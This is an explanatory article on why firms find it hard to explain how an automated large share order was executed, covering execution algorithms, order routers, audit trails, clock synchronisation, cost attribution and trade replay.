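# Why trading firms struggle to explain how an automated trade was executed

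## How an order is executed and what it means to explain a trade

Pension funds, insurers and other large investors often want to buy more of a share than the market can supply at one price. If an investor placed its whole order on an exchange at once, its own demand would drive the price up before it had finished buying. Many therefore use an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones and sends them out over minutes or hours. Staff at the US markets regulator, the SEC (2014), distinguish these programs from high-frequency trading, in which a firm uses very fast machines to trade for its own profit.

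The execution algorithm is one link in the execution chain, the series of automated systems that a large order passes through before it becomes trades. The investor, a broker, a software supplier and an exchange may each own one of these systems. Afterwards, these firms can usually explain what happened to the order but often cannot explain why, partly because people mean at least three different things when they ask why. To illustrate these meanings, suppose that a fund wants to buy 100,000 shares of a company trading at 50.00.

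### From the fund to the broker

The portfolio manager first decides which share to buy and how many. That may take weeks of research, or almost no human time at a fund that picks shares by model. The manager then enters the order in an order management system, a program that tracks positions and cash and checks each order against the firm's own rules and the regulator's. *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) describes how the system may merge the order with other managers' orders for the same share, and how some firms also match it against a sister fund that is selling and send only the remainder to the market. The order that reaches the trading desk may therefore differ from the one the manager gave, so a question about "the fund's order" can already be ambiguous.

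The trading desk chooses a broker, an algorithm and its settings, typically within minutes. It sends the broker the parent order, which is the client's whole order and specifies the share, the quantity, a start and an end time, and any limits, such as a top price of 50.40 or a cap of 10 per cent of the volume traded in the market. Those limits are most of the control that the client keeps. Beason and Wahal studied 2.3 million parent orders that 961 institutions sent to one large US broker between 2012 and 2016. They found that clients used the limits a great deal and often cancelled orders midway, but they write that the client has no influence over the mechanics of execution. The client also cannot always tell from the broker's name who wrote the algorithm, since large providers let smaller brokers sell their algorithms under their own names.

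At many investment firms, a program that traders call an algo wheel also chooses the broker. Global Trading's *Trading Smarter With Algo Wheels* describes wheels that give every broker the same odds of receiving an order, wheels whose odds the desk sets by hand, and wheels that adjust the odds using outside data. T. Rowe Price, a US asset manager, has used one since 2009. Its head of equity trading, Mehmet Kinak, describes the process there as spreading 1,000 trades evenly over five suppliers, seeing which do well with small companies and which with heavily traded shares, and then recalibrating. Kinak told Pugh in *Wheels on fire*, a 2024 trade-press article, that desks now also sort orders by size and difficulty beforehand, so that brokers compete on similar orders.

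Eisler and Muhle-Karbe (2024), in *Optimizing Broker Performance Evaluation through Intraday Modeling of Execution Cost*, give the wheel two aims, to cut costs now and to collect data on each broker for later. If the 100,000 shares went to Broker C, the true reason may therefore be that a random draw picked C, partly because the desk wanted to learn more about that broker. The desk can defend drawing at random across a thousand orders, but it can say little about this order beyond the odds it had set. Shortly before the EU's MiFID II trading rules came in, Markets Media reported the brokerage firm ITG's sales case for one such wheel, which was that it would help to "justify the best-ex process". "Best-ex" is best execution, a broker's or manager's legal duty to seek the best result for the client. The wheel helps to justify the way a desk chooses brokers, which does not answer a client's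 question about a single fill.

### The schedule and the departures from it

Once the parent order arrives, the broker's algorithm begins splitting it into child orders. *Bayesian Trading Cost Analysis and Ranking of Broker Algorithms* (2019) sorts these algorithms into two groups. Liquidity-seeking algorithms search for large blocks, mostly in dark pools (private venues that do not display orders before they trade), and generally have no benchmark to meet. Schedule-based algorithms aim to match or beat a defined benchmark, and the choice among them often depends mainly on the trader's preferences and the manager's instructions.

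The simplest schedule buys equal slices over time. An order for 100,000 shares, spread over a trading day of six and a half hours, comes to about 256 shares a minute. Another common schedule follows the market's usual pattern of volume. If 12 per cent of a day's trading usually takes place in the first half-hour, the algorithm aims to buy 12,000 shares in that half-hour, and the fund's average price should end up near the market's average price for the day. A variant buys a fixed share of actual trading volume. At 10 per cent, the order is complete only after a million shares have changed hands, so its finishing time can't be known in advance.

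Other schedules come out of a calculation that minimises cost. Karpe (2020), in *An overall view of key problems in algorithmic trading and recent progress*, sets out the two models behind most of them. The economists Bertsimas and Lo start from a simple description of the price:

$$P_t = P_{t-1} + \theta S_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the number of shares bought in period $t$, $\theta$ is the amount by which each share bought pushes up the price, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. If the fund must buy $\bar S$ shares in total, a little algebra gives its expected bill:

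$$P_0 \bar S + \frac{\theta}{2}\Big(\bar S^2 + \sum_t S_t^2\Big)$$

Only the last sum depends on how the algorithm splits the order. That sum is smallest when all slices are equal, so equal slices cost the least in a market this simple.

Almgren and Chriss add the risk that the price moves while the fund waits. Their measure of cost is implementation shortfall, the difference between what the trades cost and what they would have cost at the price when the order was given, 50.00 in the example. They minimise

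$$U = E + \lambda V, \qquad V = \sigma^2 \sum_k \tau x_k^2$$

where $E$ is the expected shortfall, $V$ its variance, $x_k$ the number of shares still to trade after period $k$, $\tau$ the length of a period, $\sigma$ the volatility of the share and $\lambda$ the client's dislike of risk. Because $x_k$ enters as a square, a large unfinished order weighs heavily, and a higher $\lambda$ moves the buying forward. With a moderately high value, an order in four parts might come out as 41,300, 26,300, 18,000 and 14,400 shares. With $\lambda$ at zero the four parts would be equal.

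None of this is hard to explain. If someone asks why the algorithm aimed to buy 256 shares in a given minute, they can be shown the division that produced the number. In *A Modular Framework for Reinforcement Learning Optimal Execution*, De Meer Pardo, Auth and Dascalu (2022) list concerns about explainability among the reasons a handful of well-known, rule-based algorithms dominate what brokers sell.

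But the schedule only sets a target, and the algorithm still has to choose a price for each child order. It can send a limit order, which names the highest price the fund will pay, then waits in a queue and may never trade. Or it can pay the seller's asking price and trade almost at once. Beason and Wahal found that the average parent order in their data, worth $287,000, stayed in the market for 84 minutes and produced 126 child orders, about one every 40 seconds, of which only 38 traded. The example order is worth 5 million and would presumably produce many more. Algorithms also drift from their schedules on purpose. Eisler and Muhle-Karbe model this drift as random fluctuation around equal slices. The fluctuation stands in for things such as the broker's very short-term price forecasts, which, they note, the broker does not tell the client even afterwards. So anyone can check the target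 against a formula, but the client may know only that the algorithm departed from it, and not why.

### Routers, venues and other firms' algorithms

A smart order router picks the venue for each child order and works far faster than the schedule. *Optimal order placement in limit order markets* (2012) presents a method that computed a split across 12 exchanges in under 200 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop. Live use would be faster still, because the router would read a ready-made split from a table, send the orders, and then use the fills to correct the table, with each correction taking a fraction of a millisecond. *Optimal split of orders across liquidity pools* (Laruelle, Lehalle and Pagès, 2009) also develops procedures that adjust each venue's share as results come in.

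Whether a router counts as an algorithm in the legal sense depends on what it does besides forwarding orders. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, addresses this in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The definition of algorithmic trading excludes a simple router that only forwards an order to a venue, but includes a smart router that sets any other term of the order, such as its price or size. It also includes automatic re-routing of the unfilled remainder in response to live prices, even if only the venue changes. The briefing also lists automated choice between execution strategies, so a wheel that picked the type of algorithm as well as the broker would seem to qualify too.

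At the venue, a matching engine pairs buyers with sellers by fixed rules. Most exchanges fill the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest to arrive. Beason and Wahal report that limit orders priced to trade immediately took a median of 0.12 seconds to fill, among those that did fill. About a fifth did not trade at all. Some lost to a faster buyer, some went to a venue with no seller at that price, and others required a minimum size that the seller could not meet.

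The fund's order trades against other firms' algorithms, which nobody in the fund's chain controls. Sagade, Scharnowski and Westheide (2026), in *Broker colocation and the execution costs of customer and proprietary orders*, cite Swedish evidence that high-frequency traders sell to a large buyer early on and later start buying alongside it. In their own European data, from May 2013, costs were nearly 5 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) higher for each additional 10 percentage points of trading against high-frequency firms that initiated the trades, unless the broker had placed its own servers beside the exchange's. They also found that brokers' own parent orders were clearly cheaper to execute than customers', although the individual child orders differed only slightly in price, and they conclude that the result depends on how the algorithm manages the order over time. Somebody who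 inspects the fills one at a time and finds each of them reasonable can therefore miss why the whole order was expensive.

Each layer leaves a record. Firms exchange orders through a common message format called FIX, which has numbered fields for details such as price, size and how long the order stays valid. For every child order, Beason and Wahal could see the times of submission, cancellation and fill to the millisecond, the limit price, the venue, whether the order was visible, and the fee paid or rebate earned. The fills then travel back up to the fund, with a new timestamp at each step. The order management system divides the shares among the firm's portfolios by a preset rule.

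### What counts as an explanation

At 11:14, the algorithm working the example order has bought 31,000 shares, and its volume schedule calls for 33,100. It issues a child order for 400 shares at the asking price, 50.06. The router sends it to Exchange B, where it trades within a fifth of a second.

A trace is a list of those events in time order, with what each system received and did. It shows what happened, which is enough for some purposes.

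A causal explanation identifies the inputs or rules that would have changed the outcome had they been different. For this trade, it might say that the algorithm paid the asking price because it was 2,100 shares behind schedule, and it does so whenever it is more than 2,000 behind. At 1,900, it would have kept waiting at a lower price. The router chose Exchange B because that exchange showed the most shares at 50.06. This kind of explanation is useful because it can be proved wrong. Someone with the program and the inputs as they stood at 11:14 can test it by changing the number and running the step again.

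A justification gives reasons why the handling of an order served the client or met a rule. In this case, the fund had asked to stay close to the market's volume, a small payment for 400 shares reduced the risk of a large unfinished order at the close, and the broker's policy allowed it.

A firm can trace a trade and correctly explain its cause even when the trade was not justified. If the router had preferred Exchange B because it pays the broker a rebate, the trace would look the same and the causal explanation would be complete and correct, but the justification would fail. A good result doesn't show that the handling was sound either. If a faulty volume forecast made the algorithm buy early, just before the price rose, the client would do well, and a person who looked only at the result might call the handling sound despite the error.

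A similar distinction appears in *The Question That Reveals Whether a Quant Manager Can Explain a Single Trade*, a blog post of 18 August 2026 on the website of CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts. The post suggests that investors name one trade from the last quarter and ask the fund manager why the model made it. In the author's experience, weak answers describe the pipeline: the list of eligible shares, the signals, the optimiser and the risk model. That description may be accurate, but it doesn't show why the model bought this share in that week. A strong answer reconstructs the decision from the signals present at the time and connects them to an economic reason, so that the manager has justified the trade as well as traced it. Some managers fall between the two because they can name the signals but can't say why they should have had that effect. The author finds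 it concerning when a manager points to overall performance instead.

The post is one author's opinion, based on a year of meetings with managers, and it gives no count of meetings or answers. It concerns the choice of shares, which comes before execution, but its distinction between a pipeline description and a reconstruction applies to execution too. "Our algorithm follows a volume forecast and our router ranks venues by fill rate" describes a pipeline, whereas "it was 2,100 shares behind at 11:14" begins a reconstruction. The post also warns against treating feature attribution, which assigns each input of a model a portion of its output, as a sufficient explanation of why the model acted.

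The proposed test looks weaker in how an investor would judge the answers. A fluent manager can give an economic explanation for almost any trade after the fact. An investor can judge in a meeting whether the explanation is plausible, but someone would have to rerun the model with the signal changed to find out whether it is true.

### Who asks, and what they need

A client mostly wants justification. The fund wants to know whether the broker looked after its order and whether to use that broker again, and its own investors may ask it the same thing. It needs enough of a trace to check the broker's account, and it becomes interested in causes when something has gone wrong. It cannot judge how well an order was handled from the cost of that order alone. Eisler and Muhle-Karbe model an order for 2,000 stock-index futures, using settings they consider typical. The expected cost is about $195,000,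 but ordinary market movement gives the measured cost a standard deviation of about $2.9 million. Even with 1,000 such orders, the usual method would not reliably distinguish either part of the cost from zero. They propose estimates that are six to seven times more precise, but these are also meant for ranking brokers over many orders. To assess a single order, the client therefore has to ask about the reasons for the broker's decisions.

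Regulators begin with the trace, which has to be complete and has to line up across firms, and then need to connect what they see in the market to whatever produced it. ESMA describes how hard that can be when a firm runs many algorithms at once. Firms do not even agree on what one strategy is: some lump many instruments and venues together, while others claim to run thousands. Regulators also look past individual trades to the way a firm governs its programs. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), from the UK regulator, checked a sample of firms that trade on their own account against RTS 6, the technical standard on governing and testing trading algorithms. The justification a regulator wants refers to a rule, and it may have little to do with whether the client was content. (What the law obliges firms to explain is a separate and less settled matter.)

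Inside the firm, the explanation people need depends on their job. The developer who must stop the algorithm from paying 50.06 too readily needs the cause, down to the threshold of 2,000 shares, but doesn't need a justification. A trader watching the order needs to know quickly whether to let it run or switch it off. Compliance staff need an account in words that they can defend to an outsider. Pugh reports that this is difficult for algorithms built on machine learning, because neither the desk nor the provider can easily explain the decision in terms compliance teams can understand. ESMA expects a firm to maintain an adequate understanding of any algorithm it uses, including one it bought from someone else.

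### Opacity, secrecy, complexity and learning

An order's handling is opaque to anyone who cannot work out, from the records and access they have, why it went as it did. This opacity can come from secrecy, from complexity, or from the use of a model that was learned from data instead of written by programmers. It is useful to distinguish these causes because they have different remedies.

When the obstacle is secrecy, somebody knows the answer but does not share it. Beason and Wahal write that brokers withhold data for fear of revealing their designs, and that institutions withhold theirs because faster traders could exploit it. The fund may be unable to explain the rule about 2,000 shares even though the broker's developer can find it in a single line of code. Disclosure would solve this problem but would hurt the business of whoever disclosed.

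A trade can be too complex to explain even when nobody is withholding information. Every rule in the chain may be written down and readable, but the outcome at 11:14 may still depend on how the schedule, the router, the venue's matching rules and several other firms' orders combined. Beason and Wahal, for example, had data on every child order to the millisecond, but they still could not separate out the orders that should have traded on arrival, because they lacked the full order instructions and the exchanges' matching protocols. More data and more time would help, though the analysis may cost more than the trade was worth.

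In a learned model, no person wrote the rule. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulated market, receives a numerical reward for good results, and adjusts its internal settings until the rewards improve. De Meer Pardo and colleagues list the black-box character of such execution strategies among their main disadvantages. Even if the broker publishes all of the settings, its own developers may find no line that corresponds to "more than 2,000 shares behind". It is uncertain how many client orders go through such models. In Pugh's article, the head of electronic trading at the bank Berenberg doubted that they would spread widely, whereas ESMA (2026) referred to the "extended use" of artificial intelligence in algorithmic trading when announcing its briefing.

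Some systems that learn are still easy to explain. The adaptive routers described above learn a short table, readable by anyone, of what proportion of an order to send to each venue. If the router sent 30 per cent of the order to Exchange B on Tuesday, it did so because of the fills up to that moment, and a firm that has kept those fills and the starting table can recompute the figure. If the router has overwritten the starting table and the firm kept no copy, the firm cannot recover the reason, even though the method was simple and nobody concealed anything.

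## Analysis of the execution chain: why full records can leave a trade unexplained

Even if the firm had kept its router's starting table, and every other program in the chain were ordinary written code with a complete log, an investigator would still struggle to explain the 400 shares bought at 11:14. The logs belong to several firms and may not line up. Every layer contributes to the order's cost, and there is no natural way to divide it among them. Nobody can observe what would have happened under a different choice, the cost of any one order is mostly due to chance, and the programs have often changed by the time somebody asks. A firm can address part of this by rerunning written code, which it can do exactly if it stored the inputs.

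### Records and clocks that belong to different firms

The example order has one number in the fund's order management system and another at the broker. Each child order has its own number, and Exchange B assigns another when the order for 400 shares arrives. To trace those shares, an investigator has to join the records, and each join needs a field that both firms hold. If the fund's system merged two managers' orders before sending them, each fill must also be divided between the managers, in proportions that only the fund can supply.

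US regulators have worked on this problem for decades. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), brokers answered trading enquiries on blue paper forms until an electronic version replaced them in the late 1980s. Legal settlements in 1996 and 2000 then produced separate audit trails for Nasdaq shares and for options. Combining these sources was slow and prone to error because some shared no key field and others shared one too coarse to match records reliably. In 2012, two years after the flash crash in US share prices, the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build a single Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). They reported it fully in place in July 2024. It is now US regulators' only source of order-level information across markets.

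CAT links many of the records for regulators but is much less useful to anyone else, since a fund cannot look up its broker's records there. It covers orders and trades, so it does not record a threshold of 2,000 shares or the volume forecast behind it. The SEC estimated in 2016 that the system would cost about $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges and FINRA initially approved a 2025 budget of more than $248 million. The SEC has since let them remove customers' names and addresses, so regulators still rely on older systems for that information. Markets Media's *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should Be Made to CAT* reproduces a 2026 letter in which the SEC chair calls for further changes to CAT's costs, governance and funding.

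Even well-joined records may not show which of two events came first. Suppose the broker logs the router's decision at exactly 11:14:07, and Exchange B logs a cheaper offer 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) later. If each clock may be wrong by up to 100 microseconds, the broker's could be 100 slow and the exchange's 100 fast, which would put the offer 50 microseconds before the decision. The logs therefore can't establish whether the router missed the offer because it did not exist yet. If the two clocks have maximum errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, the order of the events is certain only when their logged times differ by more than $e_1 + e_2$, which here is 200 microseconds.

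The strictest clock synchronisation limit in the current EU and US rules is 100 microseconds. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025) requires venues and their members to synchronise their clocks with Coordinated Universal Time. The limits are in the Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025). The regulation's clock articles have applied since 2 March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ*. For the US, the CAT NMS Plan's *What are the CAT clock synchronization standards for CAT Reporters?* lists the limits for firms that report to CAT.

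| Whose clock | Largest permitted error, EU | Largest permitted error, US |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange that processes a message within 1 millisecond | 100 microseconds | 100 microseconds |
| Slower exchange | 1 millisecond | 100 microseconds |
| Broker or other member, high-frequency trading | 100 microseconds | 50 milliseconds |
| Broker or other member, other algorithmic trading | no figure | 50 milliseconds |
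| Voice trading (EU), manual order events (US) | 1 second | 1 second |

The gap in the EU column is odd. An execution algorithm that sends a child order every 40 seconds might well not count as high-frequency trading, and the annex does not make clear which limit would then apply.

In the US, the timestamps in a broker's log and an exchange's log can differ by 50.1 milliseconds, and those in two brokers' logs by 100. Kara Stein, then an SEC commissioner, objected to this when the SEC considered the plan for CAT. Markets Media reported her as saying that, with timestamps 50 milliseconds out, regulators could determine the sequence of only 8 per cent of unrelated share trades. The exchanges and FINRA later surveyed brokers about their clocks and concluded, in the CAT NMS Plan's *Clock Synchronization Assessment* (2017), that the clock standard did not need to change.

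Finer timestamps don't solve this. Fast EU venues must now record times to a tenth of a microsecond, while the UK clock table in the FCA's handbook, as of January 2025, required one microsecond. Both rules allow the clock to be off by 100 microseconds, so the last few digits don't help when comparing two firms' logs.

Stein's figure applies only to unrelated events. A fill cannot come before the order it fills, so the sequence of those two events is clear even if the clocks disagree. The broker can also find out whether its router had received the cheaper offer before making its decision without using the exchange's clock, provided the router's log lists price updates and decisions in the sequence in which it handled them. Clock error mostly limits questions about other firms, such as whether one raised its price before or after the fund's order appeared. The European Commission also requires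 firms to identify the exact point in their systems where they apply a timestamp. That seems sensible, because "the time of the order" could mean when the program made the decision or when the message left the firm's systems.

### Dividing a cost between layers

Implementation shortfall, the cost measure in the Almgren–Chriss model, goes back to 1988, when the economist André Perold compared a real portfolio with one on paper that trades at once at the current price. For an order to buy $Q$ shares when the price is $P_0$, the shortfall is

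$$IS = \sum_j q_j\,(p_j - P_0) + \Big(Q - \sum_j q_j\Big)(P_T - P_0) + F$$

where $q_j$ is the number of shares in fill $j$, $p_j$ the price of that fill, $P_T$ the price when the order ends and $F$ the fees. The middle term charges the order for shares it failed to buy before the price rose. Suppose that the example order ends the day with 90,000 shares bought at an average of 50.06, that the price is then 50.20, and that fees come to 600. The shortfall is 5,400 for the shares bought, 2,000 for those missed and 600 in fees. That makes 8,000, or 16 basis points of an order worth 5 million.

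Such figures are comparable only if they use the same definition. De Meer Pardo and colleagues describe implementation shortfall as the difference between market prices at the start and end of the transaction, which would be 40 basis points here, no matter what the fund paid. The result also depends on the benchmark. *Realtime market microstructure analysis* (Azencott, Beri and colleagues, 2013) lists several that a broker's desk might use, including the price on arrival, the closing price and the market's average price over the period. The fund's average of 50.06 is 12 basis points worse than the arrival price, 28 better than the close and, if the market's average was 50.08, 4 better than that. A broker that chose its benchmark after the trade could often pick one that made its performance look good.

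The three parts of the shortfall are kinds of cost, and none of them belongs to a single layer of the chain. The 5,400 depends on how fast the schedule bought, how long the algorithm waited at lower prices, where the router sent the child orders, and what everyone else was doing. Suppose that a broker replaces both its schedule and its router, and that it somehow knows the exact average cost of every combination, in basis points:

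| | Old router | New router |
|---|---|---|
| Old schedule | 10 | 9 |
| New schedule | 7 | 3 |

The two changes together save 7. If the broker counts the schedule first, the schedule saves 3 (from 10 to 7) and the router then saves 4 (from 7 to 3). If it counts the router first, the router saves 1 and the schedule saves 6. All these figures are correct, but the schedule's saving is twice as large when it is counted second, because each change saves more when the other is already in place. For example, the new schedule might leave more child orders waiting at low prices, which produces its full saving only when the new router sends them to venues with short queues.

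The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a general rule for such cases in 1953. Take every sequence in which the participants could join, note what each one adds when it joins, and average over the sequences. With $N$ the set of $n$ participants and $v(S)$ the gain that a group $S$ achieves on its own, participant $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

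The schedule therefore gets $(3+6)/2 = 4.5$ and the router $(4+1)/2 = 2.5$, which add up to 7. It is the only rule under which the shares always add up to the total, participants who contribute equally get equal shares, a participant who adds nothing gets nothing, and the shares from two separate ventures can simply be summed. (Some methods of feature attribution for learned models apply the same formula to a model's inputs.)

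These properties make the Shapley value a fair way to split a bonus between two teams, but not a causal explanation. No experiment with these programs would produce a change of 4.5. The new schedule saves 3 if the broker installs it alone, and costs rise by 6 if the broker removes it and keeps the new router. A client who asks what the new schedule achieved has to say what to compare it with.

Filling in the table also takes a lot of data. With five layers instead of two (say the wheel, the schedule, the pricing of child orders, the router and the choice among a venue's order types), there are 32 combinations and 120 sequences. Some combinations will never run because the layers usually belong to different firms, and nobody can attach one broker's old router to another broker's new schedule.

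### The trade that did not happen

To fill in the table for one order, the broker would have to execute that order four times in the same market, but it can execute the order only once.

An obvious substitute is historical replay, in which an analyst runs a different schedule against recorded prices. Suppose the fund buys steadily from the morning, the price rises to 50.10 by 14:00, and the analyst wants to know whether it would have been cheaper to wait until then to start. The replay starts the later schedule at 50.10, but the fund's own buying may have caused, say, 0.06 of the rise. Had the fund waited, the price might have been 50.04, so the replay makes waiting look too expensive. It also makes waiting look too cheap, because it assumes that buying the 100,000 shares in the afternoon wouldn't push the price up. The analyst can't tell which error is larger without knowing how much the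 fund's earlier buying raised the price, and the recorded prices don't show that.

Other traders' reactions complicate a replay further. In the Swedish evidence described earlier, high-frequency firms first sold to a large buyer and later began buying alongside it. If a replay tests what would have happened had the buyer started later, the recorded data still include those firms' reactions to trades the buyer would not yet have made.

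De Meer Pardo and colleagues are unusually open about what their simulator leaves out. They built it from records of bitcoin futures on the exchange Binance for 20 days in June 2021, with a snapshot of the ten best prices on each side every tenth of a second. The simulator misses orders that came and went between snapshots, so it may underestimate the volume on offer. It may also overestimate that volume, because the simulated algorithm can trade twice with an order that appears in two snapshots. It leaves out exchange fees and orders beyond the ten best prices. It also assumes that every order reaches the market within a tenth of a second and that no one reacts to what the algorithm does.

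Most of these faults have a remedy. According to de Meer Pardo and colleagues, a full record of every order placed, cancelled and filled would help with the volume and depth problems, and fees and delays are fairly easy for somebody who knows the venue to deal with. Accounting for market reaction, however, requires a model of how other traders behave. An analyst who adds such a model can get an answer for any alternative, but the answer depends on the model. De Meer Pardo and colleagues also warn that an algorithm's performance in one simulated market need not carry over to another. This suggests that a firm could defend or condemn the same decision by choosing a different simulator.

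### One order against the noise

Firms can't observe how the same order would have done with a different algorithm, but they can compare average results. An algo wheel can randomly send similar orders to algorithm A or algorithm B. With enough orders, the effects of chance average out, though the number needed is surprisingly large.

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the cost of one order, and $\delta$ the true difference in average cost between the algorithms. If each algorithm receives $n$ independent orders, the measured difference between their averages has a standard error of

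$$SE = \sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

A test at the conventional 5 per cent significance level reports a difference when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80 per cent chance of passing that test, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting $\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,SE$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With a standard deviation of 50 basis points and a true difference of 2 basis points, this is $2 \times 7.84 \times 625$, or 9,800 orders for each algorithm.

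The 50 basis points is an assumption, but a reasonable one. In the Almgren–Chriss model, the cost of an order that buys equal slices over a fraction $T$ of the trading day has a standard deviation of $\sigma_{day}\sqrt{T/3}$. For a share with annual volatility of 30 per cent, the daily standard deviation $\sigma_{day}$ is about 189 basis points, if we ignore the difference between daytime and overnight moves. The average order in Beason and Wahal's data lasted 84 minutes of a 390-minute day, which gives 51 basis points. An order that takes all day has a standard deviation of 109 basis points, and a desk would then need about 47,000 orders per algorithm.

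In Eisler and Muhle-Karbe's published futures example, the standard deviation is about 15 times the expected cost, compared with 5 times in the invented case above, where the cost is 10 basis points and the standard deviation is 50. At the higher ratio, a firm would need about 87,000 orders per broker to detect a saving of one fifth. The ratio comes from a model rather than a sample of real orders, but it suggests that 9,800 is, if anything, low.

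Few clients trade that much. The institutions in Beason and Wahal's data sent their broker an average of about 2,400 orders each over five years, spread across the broker's whole range of algorithms. That is a quarter of the number needed for one side of the comparison.

A desk can reduce the number of orders it needs by removing some of the noise. The required sample falls with the square of the standard deviation, so halving the noise cuts the sample to a quarter. If the six- to sevenfold gain in precision from Eisler and Muhle-Karbe's estimates meant an equal fall in the standard deviation, 200 to 270 orders would be enough. A simpler correction is to compare the fund's price with the market's average. This removes much of the general movement, but an order that makes up a tenth of the volume also makes up a tenth of that average, and may have pushed up the rest of it too.

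The formula also holds only if the orders are independent. Azencott and colleagues found that extreme market conditions come in clusters and hit many shares at once, so a desk may learn little more from fifty orders on one volatile afternoon than from five. Running both algorithms on the same days helps, because some of the shared movement then cancels out.

Even a successful comparison of algorithms does little to explain the cost of a single order. A desk may have established a difference of 2 basis points between algorithms, but the costs of single orders still vary by 50. If a client complains that an order cost 60 basis points, the most likely reason is that the market moved, whichever algorithm handled it. That explanation is often true, but a broker whose algorithm made a mistake can also give it.

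Trading firms call this work transaction cost analysis, and some versions try to find reasons as well as averages. Azencott and colleagues, some of them at the brokerage Cheuvreux, designed one that runs while orders are still live. Every five minutes, it ranks the 200 to 700 orders in progress and marks the worst 3 or 5 per cent as bad. It then searches for the market conditions that best predict which orders are bad, such as volatility, recent price movement and the spread, which is the gap between the best buying and selling prices. It also considers how unusual each value is for that share. The trader receives a short list of these conditions and can then change the algorithm's settings, pause it or take over by hand.

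The paper's abstract describes this as discovering the causes of poor performance, which seems too strong because the method measures predictive power. A rising price may predict that a buy order is going badly, but the order itself may be raising the price, and the paper notes that a trader's actions affect later market conditions. The method also needs no knowledge of how the algorithm works. That is convenient for a desk that uses several brokers' algorithms, but it means the analysis can't identify the rule that turned a wide spread into a bad fill. Since the worst few per cent always count as bad, the list of suspects appears even in five minutes when every order went well. The method is probably best thought of as an alarm that shows a trader which orders to look at.

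### Old versions and lost market states

The algorithm may change while a desk is still collecting its sample. The average institution in Beason and Wahal's data sent that broker about 120 orders a quarter, assuming it traded throughout the period. If the broker revises its algorithm every quarter, such a client has only about 120 orders from each version, and a five-year average combines results from about 20 versions.

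Explaining a July order in October requires the program as it was in July. If the threshold was 2,000 shares then and a developer has since lowered it to 1,500, running the current program on the July order will give a clear, repeatable explanation that is wrong. Much else changes too. The volume forecast may be new every morning, exchanges revise their fees, and the adaptive routers described earlier correct their tables after every batch of fills. Firms that use learned models may retrain them continually, which De Meer Pardo and colleagues imitate by retraining their models over successive five-day periods. Settings can also change during a single order, because traders adjust them while it is running, as Azencott and colleagues intend them to do. If a trader made the algorithm more aggressive at 11:05, that change is part of the reason for the purchase at 11:14, but a record that covers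 only the program will omit it.

The firm also needs a record of the market data its algorithm received. It can often buy historical prices later, but those show only what the exchange published and when. They do not show whether the broker's own feed was 3 milliseconds late or dropped a message, and the router could act only on the data that had reached it. A firm that stores a snapshot every tenth of a second loses the data its programs received and responded to between snapshots. Storing all of it takes a lot of space. The plan for CAT expected 58 billion records a day, and the SEC reports that actual volumes have been significantly higher.

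### Exact replay and how far it reaches

A strong objection to much of this is that a program that starts in the same state and receives the same inputs in the same sequence produces the same outputs every time. Real trading systems can behave differently from one run to the next because they read the clock, draw random numbers, or run several tasks at once that finish in varying order, but engineers can log all of these or design them out. A broker that has done so can load July's program as it stood at 11:13, feed it the stored messages, and watch it buy the 400 shares again. The broker can then change 2,100 shares behind schedule to 1,900, rerun the program, and see the program wait. None of this requires statistics or trust in a developer's memory or a salesperson's story.

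De Meer Pardo and colleagues recommend a test of this kind as a routine check on a simulator, in which two identical algorithms, given identical data and settings, must produce identical trade logs. If the logs differ, some module has probably altered the historical data or failed to reset itself. They also advise using exact decimal arithmetic to avoid rounding errors. On this view, a firm that cannot replay its trades has chosen not to pay for the ability to do so. The clock rules are consistent with this view. US exchanges must keep their clocks accurate to within 100 microseconds, while the brokers who send them orders are allowed an error 500 times as large. More accurate clocks exist, but the exchanges and FINRA decided that brokers did not need them.

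Within a single firm, the objection is largely right. Replay handles old versions and shows what data the router had without comparing clocks. It also shows what the algorithm would have done with a different input, which is the causal explanation a developer needs. It can even reveal that an order was routed for a bad reason. If the broker suspects that its router favours Exchange B for the rebate, it can set the rebate to zero and rerun the decision. If the order now goes somewhere else, the rebate determined the venue, which fill data alone could hardly show so clearly.

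The replay becomes less reliable once it sends an order that differs from the real one. At 1,900 shares behind, the algorithm would have bid 50.05 and waited, and the replay correctly shows that order leaving the broker. It can't show whether anyone would have sold at that price, because the stored messages come from a market in which the fund bought 400 shares at 50.06. From then on, the algorithm is reacting to events that might have gone differently. For 400 shares in a heavily traded company, the error over the next few seconds may be small enough for an analyst to reasonably ignore. Over hundreds of child orders, it can build up until the replay has little to do with what would have happened.

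Several firms could try to replay the order together. If Exchange B had also stored its inputs, it could put the order at 50.05 into its queue, rerun its matching engine, and find out which of the recorded sell orders would have reached it. But other firms' algorithms would have seen the new order too, and their logs show only how they responded to the old one. The firms can therefore reconstruct what happened by pooling their records, but to reconstruct an alternative they would also have to run everyone's code, in the version used that day. Brokers already withhold data for fear of revealing their designs, so they seem unlikely to share the programs themselves. Even with every program, the firms could not rerun the decision of a human trader who was watching the price and chose to sell.

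More investment would therefore help a great deal with records, clocks and versions, including across firms if they or their regulators insisted on it. It would help much less in determining whether handling the order differently would have been cheaper.

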